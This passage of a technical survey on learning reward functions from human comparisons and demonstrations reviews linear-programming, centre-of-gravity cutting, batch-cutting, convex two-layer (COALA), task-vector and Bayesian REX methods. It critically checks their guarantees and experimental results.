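*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls this the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over the set. Suppose again that answer A cites a source, answer B does not, and three people all prefer A. The weight $w$ then lies between 0 and 1. Choosing A is right under every reward in this range, so its worst-case loss is zero. But if the task is to estimate how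 much better A is, the best guess is 0.5, which may be off by as much as 0.5.

### A linear program for comparisons and demonstrations

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and standard solvers handle large ones reliably. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, use linear programs to learn rewards from comparisons, from an expert's demonstrations, or from both. The variables include a reward between −1 and 1 for each state-action pair. Each comparison adds the constraint

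$$r^\top x_i \ge -\varepsilon_r ,$$

where the features count visits to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. A positive $\varepsilon_r$ lets the reward disagree slightly with any answer, while a negative one requires the chosen trajectory to win by a margin.

Demonstrations add a variable $v(s)$ for each state, which is an upper bound on the return that any policy can get from there. Let $d_e(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the expert spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_0$ the distribution of starting states. In the idealised version, where both $d_e$ and the transition probabilities $p$ are known, the constraints are

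$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \ \text{ for all } s,a, \qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a} d_e(s,a)\,r(s,a) \le \varepsilon_g .$$

The inequalities make $v(s)$ a valid upper bound, and $\varepsilon_g$ limits how far the expert's return may fall below it. For real data, Kim and colleagues estimate $d_e$ and the transitions from the demonstrations. They keep the constraints linear by using the product $u(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\hat d_e(s,a)$ as a variable, and they add a term for estimation error.

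The all-zero reward satisfies these constraints whenever $\varepsilon_r \ge 0$, because it makes every policy equally good. When the researchers have demonstrations, they exclude it by maximising the difference in return between the expert and a policy that acts at random. If people also state how strong each preference is, the program can require a reward gap proportional to the stated strength. With comparisons alone, the researchers set $\varepsilon_r = -0.01$.

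### What the guarantees require

The guarantee for demonstrations is that the expert is nearly optimal under the recovered reward, compared with any policy that visits no state-action pair more than $B$ times as often as the expert does. The error shrinks like $B\sqrt{SA/N}$ for $N$ independent demonstrations, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Stopping each demonstration after $H$ steps adds a further error of $(1+B)\gamma^H$. In the paper's experiments, with $B=100$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $H=20$, this term is 36. The normalised returns of two policies can differ by at most 2, so the guarantee holds trivially there, even with unlimited demonstrations. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require demonstrations of 135 steps. The all-zero reward also satisfies the guarantee, so the measures taken to exclude that reward are still needed.

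The stated guarantee for comparisons is that a reward satisfying all $n$ constraints violates the constraint from a new comparison with probability at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, with confidence $1-\delta$. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single reward, but this is valid only if the reward was chosen before anyone saw the answers. With 20 state-action pairs and 19 comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, some reward satisfies all 19 constraints even if people answered by tossing coins. That reward would be wrong on half of all new comparisons, but the formula puts the limit at 28% with 95% confidence. A valid bound has to grow with the number of weights.

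### Experiments with the linear program

Kim and colleagues tested the method in random environments with ten states and two actions, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9. They ran 200 experiments for each sample size. With demonstrations alone, the linear program generally did better than a maximum likelihood method. Adding comparisons improved the linear program's results, and graded comparisons helped more than plain ones.

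With comparisons alone, its error also fell faster than that of Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method. However, the simulated evaluators in this test always chose the better trajectory. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would have done so only about 54% of the time, because the returns of two random trajectories differ so little. The test therefore satisfied the linear program's assumption but violated the pessimistic method's.

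A small example shows the advantage. Suppose $a_3$ is better than $a_2$, $a_2$ is better than $a_1$, and every answer is correct. The logistic fit's weights must sum to zero, and the weight vector's length can be at most 1. If people compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ more than about 4.4 times as often as $a_2$ with $a_3$, and never compare $a_1$ with $a_3$, the fit ranks $a_2$ above $a_3$. The length limit forces a trade-off between the two comparisons, and the fit gets the rarer one wrong. Pessimism doesn't correct this, because it penalises $a_3$ more than $a_2$. With a negative $\varepsilon_r$, the linear program needs only one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ to rank them correctly.

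### Cutting through the centre of gravity

If we can choose the comparisons, we can make each one remove a large part of the polyhedron. A theorem that Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 says how large. Any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region with $d$ dimensions leaves at most

$$1 - \Big(\frac{d}{d+1}\Big)^d \;\le\; 1 - \frac1e \approx 63\%$$

of the volume, whichever side remains. The limit is 50% for one weight and 56% for two. Ten such cuts leave at most about 1% of the volume in any number of dimensions. The centre-of-gravity method, which Levin and Newman discovered independently in 1965 according to *Convex Optimization* (2014), uses this fact to minimise convex functions.

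For a comparison, the boundary of the cut is the set of weights $w$ with $w^\top x = 0$. It passes through the centre of gravity $c$ if $c^\top x = 0$, so the right question compares two options that score equally under the reward with weights $c$.

The region can have a small volume and still leave the weights imprecise. With ten weights, a region with 1% of the original volume can still be 63% as wide in every direction. Shrinking every width tenfold means shrinking the volume by a factor of $10^{10}$. The theorem guarantees that about 50 central cuts are enough for this reduction in volume. With 1,000 weights, the corresponding number of cuts is about 5,000.

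Computing the exact centre is hard in general, but a random walk can approximate it well enough that each cut still removes a constant fraction of the volume with high probability (*Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves*, 2026). *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) bounds the volume left by a cut that misses the centre. After the region is rescaled to have unit variance in every direction, a cut at distance $\rho$ from the centre leaves at most a fraction $0.63 + \rho$ of the volume. Ten cuts, each at distance 0.18, leave at most 13%, so a fixed list of candidate pairs can work if some of the pairs are nearly tied under the central reward.

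*From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (2015) describes a substitute that is easier to compute, the Chebyshev centre. This is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the polyhedron, and a linear program can find it. Lazzati and Metelli use the same name for a different point, the one that minimises the largest distance to any feasible reward.

### The Bayesian reading

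Suppose the prior is uniform over the allowed weights. An error-free answer has probability 1 under every reward that agrees with it and 0 under every other reward, so the posterior is uniform on the polyhedron of weights that agree with all the answers. This posterior is log-concave, but it has no single most probable reward. The fraction of the original volume that remains equals the prior probability of the recorded answers.

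The centre of gravity is the posterior mean. By Grünbaum's theorem, if a question's hyperplane passes through this point, each of the two answers has a probability between 37% and 63%. Because the answers contain no noise, the question gives at least 0.95 bits of information on average, close to the maximum of 1. Choosing questions by volume or by information gain leads to the same choice here, unlike in the earlier noisy examples.

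The logistic model approaches this case as people become more consistent. As we multiply every reward gap by a larger and larger constant, the logistic curve approaches a step from 0 to 1, and the logistic posterior approaches the uniform one.

### One wrong answer and two kinds of slack

A single wrong answer rules out the true reward, and no later answer can restore it. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 answers are all correct is 12%. Contradictory answers can also rule out almost every reward. If A wins twice and loses once, the constraints $w \ge 0$ and $w \le 0$ leave only $w=0$, whereas the logistic fit to the same answers was $w=0.69$.

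The shared slack $\varepsilon_r$ enlarges this set to the range from $-\varepsilon_r$ to $\varepsilon_r$, which still doesn't favour A. Giving each comparison its own slack variable $\xi_i$ lets the majority decide:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top x_i \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

For two wins and one loss, the solution is $w=1$. The 1 on the right-hand side is needed because $w=0$ would otherwise satisfy every constraint with no penalty. This is still a linear program, but the size of the majority does not affect its solution. The solution is $w=1$ whether A wins 51 or 99 out of 100 comparisons, while the logistic estimates are 0.04 and 4.6.

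### Conservative cuts with batches

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, collect comparisons in batches and allow for some wrong answers in each. A candidate reward gets one vote for each answer in the batch that it matches. If at most a share $\gamma$ (an error rate, not a discount factor) of the $N$ answers can be wrong, the method keeps every reward with at least $(1-\gamma)N$ votes, rounded down. For example, with three comparisons and one possible error, two votes are enough. The true reward is always kept if no batch exceeds the assumed error rate.

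The rewards are neural networks, so the cuts are curved and the remaining region is not a polyhedron. Even for a linear reward, the region with at least two votes out of three is a union of overlapping polyhedra, which is generally not convex. Xie and colleagues replace the votes with smooth approximations and use gradient methods to find 16 networks in the region. They ask about a pair only if at least five of the 16 networks disagree with the rest.

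They prove that, when answers are error-free, the number of comparisons needed for a prediction error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With randomly chosen pairs, the usual bound grows like $1/\varepsilon$. Reducing the error from 10% to 0.1% therefore takes about three times as many comparisons, rather than 100 times as many. They prove no such bound for batches with wrong answers, where each cut removes less.

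In the experiments, a program compared trajectories by their true reward, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of its answers. The table gives the average true reward over five runs:

| Task | Planning with true reward | Baseline, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Baseline, 30% errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
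| Walk on two legs | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Stand up (humanoid) | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

The baseline trains three networks with a Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies reward gaps by 3, or by 10 in the cart task. This scaling assumes that people answer very consistently, so the loss heavily penalises a network for disagreeing with a wrong answer. A loss that allows for random answers, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, might have made the baseline less sensitive to wrong answers.

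Xie and colleagues also flipped answers in a way that suited the method. They flipped the same share in each batch and set $\gamma$ to that share, so the limit always held. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten contains more than two wrong answers about 32% of the time. To have a 95% chance of keeping the true reward through 100 such batches, $\gamma$ would have to be 70%, and the cuts would then remove very little. Larger batches would help, because the share of errors varies less. In practice, though, the limit may not need to be exact. On the walking task with 20% errors, setting $\gamma$ to 30% made little difference, while setting it to zero clearly hurt performance.

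A Bayesian version of this error model weights rewards instead of discarding them. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, it makes rewards that agree with it four times as probable relative to those that disagree. With a uniform prior, two wins and one loss give an 80% probability that $w$ is positive. The likelihood of each answer is a step between two positive values, so the posterior is not log-concave and can have several separate peaks.

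### Rewards that fit every possible comparison

A reward that fits the recorded comparisons may still be wrong about behaviour that nobody compared. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) ask how many comparisons it takes to find a reward that reproduces people's preferences between all possible trajectories. Such a reward is harder to learn than a good policy, but it remains useful if the environment changes.

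The reward can differ at each of $H$ steps. With error-free answers and questions fixed in advance, the worst case requires at least $H\,SA(SA-1)/2$ comparisons, one for every two state-action pairs at each step. Any two pairs could be neighbours in the true ranking, and then no other comparison reveals their order. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the task includes sorting the pairs at each step, which takes on the order of $H\,SA\log_2(SA)$ comparisons. For ten states, two actions and 20 steps, the worst case requires at least 3,800 comparisons with fixed questions and at least 1,240 with adaptive ones. Sorting the pairs within each step doesn't show whether a gain at one step outweighs a loss at another.

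Leaving out one necessary comparison can cause the largest possible error, because either of the two trajectories could then have nearly the maximum reward while the other has almost none.

If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and we know the exact probability of each choice, $H(SA-1)$ comparisons are enough, or 380 in the same example. Each probability gives a reward gap, and a chain of gaps connects all the pairs at a step. In practice, we have to estimate the probabilities by asking each question many times. Near-ties give the most precise estimates of the gaps. In large samples, a gap of 4 takes about 14 times as many answers to estimate as accurately as a gap close to zero. Drago and colleagues therefore look for a chain that links each pair to its neighbour in the ranking, although near-ties are useful only while the size of the gap is uncertain.

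Finding a good chain takes many rounds of questions. In simulations with three states, three actions and rewards up to 1, the average was between 342 and 4,300 rounds, depending on how close the result had to be to the best chain. With rewards up to 5, the averages were between 4,560 and about 191,000. A round can include 36 questions for each of the five steps. The learned rewards led to nearly optimal policies, even when the algorithm allowed for much larger errors in the reward.

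### What the strength of a preference adds

An inequality removes part of the region of possible weights, but a known choice probability $q$ gives an equation, $w^\top x = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which reduces the region's dimension by one. Ten independent equations determine ten weights exactly, whereas ten central cuts can leave 1% of the volume. Stated strengths of preference can have the same effect as known probabilities. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories can be enough to learn a linear reward with $p$ features if comparisons record the degree of preference.

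The strength of a preference matters most when improving some answers makes others worse. Suppose people prefer answer A to B on one prompt and C to D on another, and both prompts are equally common. One language model answers with A and D, the other with B and C. The inequalities alone cannot determine which model is better. If A beats B in 90% of comparisons and C beats D in 60%, the Bradley–Terry reward gaps are 2.2 and 0.4, so the model that answers with A and D is better on average.

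*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only rankings of answers can always select the best available language model. It also reports that when a model was trained with DPO, performance on some of 100 tracked validation examples got steadily worse throughout training. DPO therefore already improved performance on some prompts at the expense of others, although its data did not record which improvements mattered more.

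Win rates can supply this missing information only if the noise model is correct. If A wins 90% of the time because its advantage is obvious rather than large, the logistic formula overstates the gap. The inequality $w^\top x \ge 0$ would still give the right direction of preference, provided it came from a comparison that A won.

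## A convex output layer on a frozen language model

The convex methods described so far can fit only the last layer of a language model, because they need a reward that is a weight vector multiplied by fixed features. Feng and Pilanci's method, COALA (Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning Algorithm), fits two layers. It freezes the language model, puts a small neural network on top and trains that network by solving two convex problems in sequence. The extra layer lets the score depend on combinations of features, so that, for example, length raises the score only in answers that cite a source.

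### Listing the activation patterns

A two-layer ReLU network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j \max(0,\, u_j^\top x).$$

Hidden unit $j$ has input weights $u_j$ and an output weight $\alpha_j$, and it outputs zero whenever $u_j^\top x$ is negative. Training minimises a loss plus the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j(\lVert u_j\rVert^2+\alpha_j^2)$. The problem is not convex even when the loss is, because of this cutoff at zero and because the weights of the two layers multiply each other.

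Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found a convex problem with the same optimal value. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs. A unit with weights $u$ is on for some inputs and off for the others. A diagonal matrix $D$ records this activation pattern, with a 1 for each input where the unit is on and a 0 elsewhere, so the unit's outputs on the training data are $DXu$. While the pattern is fixed, these outputs are linear in $u$. The weights that produce the pattern are those satisfying the linear inequalities $(2D-I)Xu \ge 0$.

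The output weight can then be merged with the input weights. If $\alpha$ is positive, the unit contributes $DXv$ with $v=\alpha u$. If it is negative, the unit contributes $-DXw$ with $w=|\alpha|u$. The penalty is smallest when $\lVert u\rVert = |\alpha|$, and it then equals $\lambda\lVert v\rVert$ or $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$. Two units with the same pattern and sign can be replaced by one whose vector is the sum of theirs, which never raises the penalty. If $D_1,\dots,D_P$ are all the possible patterns, the training problem becomes

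$$\min_{v,w}\ \ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i-w_i),\,y\Big)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\lVert v_i\rVert+\lVert w_i\rVert\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge 0,\quad (2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge 0 .$$

The predictions and constraints are linear in the variables, so the problem is convex for any convex loss $\ell$. The penalty works like the L1 penalty, but it sets whole vectors to zero instead of single weights. The non-zero vectors are the hidden units of an optimal network. The two problems have the same optimal value if the original network has at least as many hidden units as there are non-zero vectors, and $n+1$ units are always enough.

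The earlier example replaced the weight $w$ with a product $ab$ and had two minima. For a given $w=ab$, the smallest value of the penalty $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is $|w|$, so merging $a$ and $b$ back into $w$ gives the objective $3\log(1+e^{-w})+|w|$, which has a single minimum at $w=0.69$.

### What sampling patterns gives up

If the inputs have rank $r$, meaning $r$ linearly independent features, the number of patterns is at most

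$$2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Three inputs with two features allow at most six of the eight conceivable patterns, but the number grows exponentially with $r$. The last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 4,096 features. For 54,825 inputs, the bound has more than 6,000 digits. Pilanci and Ergen note that unless P = NP, no exact method can avoid complexity that grows exponentially with the number of features, even for networks with two hidden units.

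COALA therefore uses only a sample of patterns. A simple way to get one is to draw random vectors $u$ and record which inputs each switches on. The problem is still convex, but its solution is the best only among networks whose units have the sampled patterns. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that sampling doesn't make the best solution worse if the sample contains every pattern of an optimal network and the network is wide enough. Normally we can't check this condition without already knowing an optimal network.

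*Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) bounds how much sampling can raise the minimum without this condition. It assumes squared loss, inputs with independent Gaussian entries, and a fixed ratio of inputs to features. With enough sampled patterns, the minimum of the sampled problem is, with high probability, at most $C\sqrt{\log 2n}$ times the true minimum, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is an unspecified constant of at least 1. For 54,825 inputs, $\sqrt{\log 2n}$ is 3.4. With 4,096 features and a 5% failure probability, the theorem requires at least 48,000 patterns.

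This result does not prove that the difference is negligible, although Feng and Pilanci cite it as proof. The bound allows the objective to be several times too high, and the features of a language model are not independent Gaussian numbers. In practice, a small sample of patterns can still work well. In an example with 300 inputs and ten features, which allows about $10^{17}$ patterns, Kim and Pilanci found that a network with about 30 units was enough for a good fit.

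### Phase one: a squared-loss fit by ADMM

The first phase trains the network with squared loss to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. The solver, CRONOS, is a version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM gives each part of the problem its own copy of the variables and gradually forces the copies to agree.

One copy fits the data, a second handles the penalty and a third handles the inequalities. Each round first updates the data copy by solving a linear system. It then shrinks the vectors in the penalty copy towards zero and replaces negative entries in the inequality copy with zero. Finally, it updates the multipliers so that the next round pushes harder to remove any remaining differences between the copies.

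After $K$ rounds, the objective of the averaged solution is within a constant times $1/K$ of the sampled problem's minimum, and the disagreement between the copies also shrinks like $1/K$. This holds for any positive value of the solver's main setting, even if the linear systems are solved only approximately, provided the errors have a finite sum.

### Phase two: a logistic fit of the last layer

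The second phase freezes the hidden layer and refits only its output weights $\theta$. Let $g$ be the outputs of the hidden units, and let the label $y$ be 1 for "chosen" and −1 for "rejected". The network assigns label $y$ the probability $\pi(y)=\sigma(y\,\theta^\top g)$. Feng and Pilanci define the reward as $\beta\log\pi$ and put it into a Bradley–Terry loss with an offset $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\gamma\Big).$$

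They treat the two labels as the only outcomes of one event, so $\pi(y_l)=1-\pi(y_w)$. Because $\sigma(t)/(1-\sigma(t))=e^t$, the logarithm of the ratio is $y_w\theta^\top g$, and the loss becomes

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-\beta\,y_w\,\theta^\top g+\gamma)\big).$$

This is logistic regression with a fixed offset, so it is convex in $\theta$.

The formula contains one feature vector, whereas the Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two. The project page, *COALA* (2026), lists extracting features for chosen and rejected answers as the first step. If $g$ describes a single answer, the network learns whether that answer resembles the chosen ones in the data, not which of two answers to a prompt is better, and whatever the two answers have in common no longer cancels. If $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$, and the chosen answer scores 5 and the rejected one 4, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is only 0.31.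 Classifying the answers separately gives a loss of 0.01 for the chosen answer and 4.02 for the rejected one, so training pushes the rejected answer's score down even though the ranking is already correct.

The proof of convexity depends on this simplification. If the two answers had separate feature vectors and the reward were still $\beta\log\sigma(\theta^\top g)$, the loss would not be convex. For example, if the chosen answer's score is held at 0 and the rejected answer has score $t$, the loss is $\log(1+2\sigma(t))$. As $t$ increases, the loss rises from 0 and levels off at about 1.10, which a convex function cannot do. The Bradley–Terry loss on $\theta^\top(g_w-g_l)$ would be convex and would compare the answers directly.

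A positive offset $\gamma$ trains the layer to separate the two labels by a margin. At $\gamma=1$ and a score of zero, "chosen" and "rejected" each get a probability of 27%, which do not add up to 100%. The loss with an offset is therefore not the negative log-likelihood of a model of human choice, so a Bayesian version of the last layer would have to leave the offset out.

### What the convergence rates cover

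For the second phase, Feng and Pilanci prove that accelerated gradient descent gets within a constant times $1/k^2$ of the minimum loss after $k$ steps. The theorem assumes that a finite minimiser exists, but none does if the network can separate the data completely. Their implementation uses AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, although convexity still rules out local minima worse than the global minimum.

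The first phase fits the hidden layer by minimising the squared loss, and the second finds the output weights that minimise the logistic loss for that hidden layer. Fitting both layers together under the logistic loss could reduce that loss further. Pilanci and Ergen's reformulation would allow this, since it works with any convex loss.

The theorems don't cover the frozen features. On features from Llama-3.1-8B, the first phase classified 90% of answers correctly for film reviews, 71% for tutoring conversations and 58% for UltraFeedback, a general data set. AdamW reached 87%, 69% and 51%, so the convex solver helped. But finding the minimum doesn't help with distinctions that are missing from the features or that a two-layer network can't extract from them.

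The theorems also don't cover the quality of generated text, and a lower training loss need not improve it. The language model's weights never change, so COALA steers the model during generation. The language model proposes candidates for the next word fragment, or token. Every five tokens, the trained network scores the text so far with each candidate added, and these scores adjust the candidates' probabilities. The network can only choose among continuations that the frozen model already proposes. With five candidates, the scoring requires up to one extra evaluation of the language model per token, which DPO doesn't need.

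Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that their method guarantees the best fit within the convex layer but can't express everything full training could. They expect this limitation to matter more when the frozen features don't capture the relevant preference, as with subtle differences in creative style, or when the task requires a fundamental change in how the model writes. They intend the method for short, factual tasks such as tutoring and following concise instructions, especially on local hardware.

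### Results on six language models

The experiments used six language models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, and four data sets. Only HelpSteer contains human ratings of answers. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and the IMDb data use the sentiment of film reviews. For EduFeedback, GPT-4o wrote 26,621 conversations between a student and a tutor. The tutor's immediate reply to a message counts as chosen and the tutor's next reply as rejected, even though that reply responds to a later message. In one example, the student asks about Baroque and Romantic music, and the rejected reply is about conductors.

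AlpacaEval2 uses a language model to judge answers against those of a reference model, here GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows this rate for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. ORPO also trains on preferences, while supervised fine-tuning trains on example conversations without comparisons.

| Training data | COALA | DPO | ORPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
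|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduFeedback | 40.90 | 40.68 | 23.87 | 10.92 |
| IMDb | 27.64 | 21.79 | 12.10 | 8.16 |
| UltraFeedback | 20.64 | 18.89 | 12.91 | 7.41 |

On EduFeedback, COALA and DPO are practically tied, with DPO slightly ahead without the length correction, at 38.53% against 38.20%. COALA's lead on IMDb is clearer. The reported standard deviations are mostly below one point, but they only measure variation between three training runs. The paper's appendix mentions averaging over twenty questions per judge. If this applies to AlpacaEval2, a win rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 11 points from the choice of questions alone.

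COALA did not always improve on supervised fine-tuning. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers, Mistral-7B trained on EduFeedback scored 6.9 with COALA and 8.1 with supervised fine-tuning alone.

For Llama-3.1-8B on EduFeedback, Feng and Pilanci report 1,805 TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) for COALA and 10,253 for DPO, so COALA needed 17.6% as much computation. Both methods started from a model with supervised fine-tuning, which took another 2,851 TFLOPs. When this is included for both, COALA needed 36% as much computation as DPO. The reported figures are probably not totals for the whole data set. Running a model of this size takes about 16 billion operations per token, so 1,805 trillion operations would cover only about two tokens per training pair.

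COALA ran on an RTX 4090 graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while the other methods ran on an A100 with 40 GB and used different software. Differences in training time therefore don't come from the algorithm alone. DPO also trained only small matrices added to the language model, so the experiments don't compare COALA with training all of the model's weights.

In a double-blind study, 107 people chose the best of four answers, one from each method. Half were students in a deep-learning class and the rest worked in technology. Participants chose COALA's answer 39.1% of the time for educational questions, against 28.8% for DPO. For film reviews, the shares were 42.7% and 24.8%. If the study is treated as 107 independent choices, as in the paper, the 10-point lead on educational questions has a 95% margin of about 15 points, so only the lead on film reviews is statistically clear. The results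 may also depend on which 25 questions were used for each data set, since COALA's share ranged from 31% to 65% across the published examples of educational questions.

### A convex search for a task vector

A robot-control study measures more directly what is lost by freezing. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) pre-train on recorded trajectories without rewards. This gives a feature vector $B(s,a)$ for each state and action, and a policy for every task vector $z$. The task vector for a reward $r$ is the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the data. If pre-training succeeds, the policy for that vector is nearly optimal for $r$, so learning a new task only requires finding the few hundred numbers in $z$.

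To find them from comparisons, Yang and colleagues assume a linear reward, $r=B^\top\psi$. The task vector is then $z=H\psi$, where $H$ is the average of $BB^\top$ and pre-training keeps it close to the identity matrix. If $b_+$ and $b_-$ are the average feature vectors of the preferred and the rejected clip, the loss for one comparison is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-z^\top H^{-1}(b_+-b_-))\big).$$

With $B$ frozen, this loss is convex in $z$. It is the Bradley–Terry loss for a linear reward and includes the feature difference that COALA's formula lacks. Each $z$ corresponds to exactly one linear reward, with weights $H^{-1}z$, although Yang and colleagues describe the search as working without a reward model.

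Their algorithm also rescales $z$ to a fixed length after every step. Vectors of a fixed length form a sphere, which is not a convex set, so local minima can reappear. Suppose there are two features and $z$ has length $\sqrt2$. The first feature wins two comparisons and loses two, and the second wins one. The best vector is $(0,\sqrt2)$, but $(0,-\sqrt2)$ is also a local minimum. Allowing shorter vectors would make the problem convex again.

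The theoretical guarantee extends Zhu and colleagues' error bound to the final policy. Let $\mu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the feature differences, and suppose that for every reward the pre-trained policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, the learned policy's shortfall is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most proportional to

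$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu+\lambda}}\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\lambda}\;+\;\varepsilon$$

for any $\lambda>0$. (The printed proposition omits the first square root, but the proof gives it.) The comparisons must inform on every direction of the weights, because the method is not pessimistic. More comparisons don't reduce $\varepsilon$, and pre-training is not convex, so nothing guarantees that $\varepsilon$ is small.

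The experiments used 2,000 comparisons per task, all made by a program. The table gives average returns over four tasks in each domain, out of a maximum of 1,000. In the column for true rewards, the task vector comes from 10,000 rewards instead of comparisons. Fine-tuning, a non-convex problem, adjusts the features and the policy as well as the task vector.

| Domain | Best earlier preference method | Search with frozen features | Frozen features, true rewards | Fine-tuning |
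|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 386 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 720 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 562 | 847 |
| PointMass | 337 | 69 | 399 | 571 |

Yang and colleagues print 345 for the frozen search on Cheetah, but their four task results average 424.

The frozen search beat the earlier methods in three domains, but fine-tuning did better in all four, by 184 to 502 points. This gap probably overstates how much freezing the features hurts performance, because fine-tuning also improves the policy. On Cheetah and Quadruped, true rewards did no better than comparisons, which suggests that the pre-trained representation and its policies limited performance. On Walker and PointMass, true rewards helped considerably.

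Fine-tuning did not make up for missing data. PointMass is a maze with four rooms, and the recorded trajectories are mostly in the top-left one. For the goal in the bottom-right room, the average return was 12 with the frozen search and 6 after fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues tested only the fine-tuned version on human comparisons. In two pen-turning tasks with 100 comparisons each, it scored 70 and 89, while an earlier method scored 76 and 75. However, 60% of the human choices in the first task and 55% in the second contradicted the true reward, so these scores are weak evidence of how well either method learns from comparisons.

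## Sampling reward functions for Atari games from ranked demonstrations

Frozen features also make it practical to draw thousands of rewards from the posterior instead of searching for a single best one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) to do this for five Atari games. The method generates 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. The standard Bayesian method of the time would have taken over ten hours on a powerful graphics card to generate a single reward. The sampled rewards give a range of values for any policy, and the low end can serve as a safety check.

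### Why each sample used to require solving the game

The standard method learns from an expert's actions instead of comparisons. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assume that an expert in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}},$$

where $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected return under reward $R$ from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The inverse temperature $\beta$ describes how reliable the expert is. At $\beta=0$ the expert acts at random, and at a very large $\beta$ the expert almost always takes the best action.

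Computing this probability for a candidate reward requires finding the optimal behaviour under that reward, which is a reinforcement learning problem, and a sampler has to do this for thousands of candidates. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the work with the PolicyWalk algorithm, which changes the reward in small steps and repairs the current optimal policy only when a change makes some other action better. This works if we can list all the states and know the transition probabilities. In an Atari game, each candidate would need its own training run, and 100,000 runs of ten hours each would take 114 years.

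The likelihood also isn't log-concave. $Q^*_R$ is the highest return of any policy, and each policy's return is linear in the reward, so $Q^*_R$ is convex in the reward, but log-concavity would need it to be concave. Ramachandran and Amir note that the posterior typically has several peaks. They prove that PolicyWalk converges quickly, but only for rewards in a cube that shrinks as the number of states grows. With a fixed $\beta$, such small rewards make all actions almost equally likely, so the posterior is nearly flat. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler for demonstrations whose steps need much less computation, so it scales better than PolicyWalk.

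### A likelihood that needs only sums of features

Bayesian REX uses the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons of whole trajectories. If the reward of a state is $w^\top\phi(s)$, the probability of the recorded rankings is

$$\prod_{(i,j)} \sigma\big(\beta\, w^\top(\Phi_j - \Phi_i)\big), \qquad \Phi_i = \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \phi(s),$$

where the product runs over all pairs in which trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. Nothing in this formula depends on optimal behaviour, so the sampler never has to play the game.

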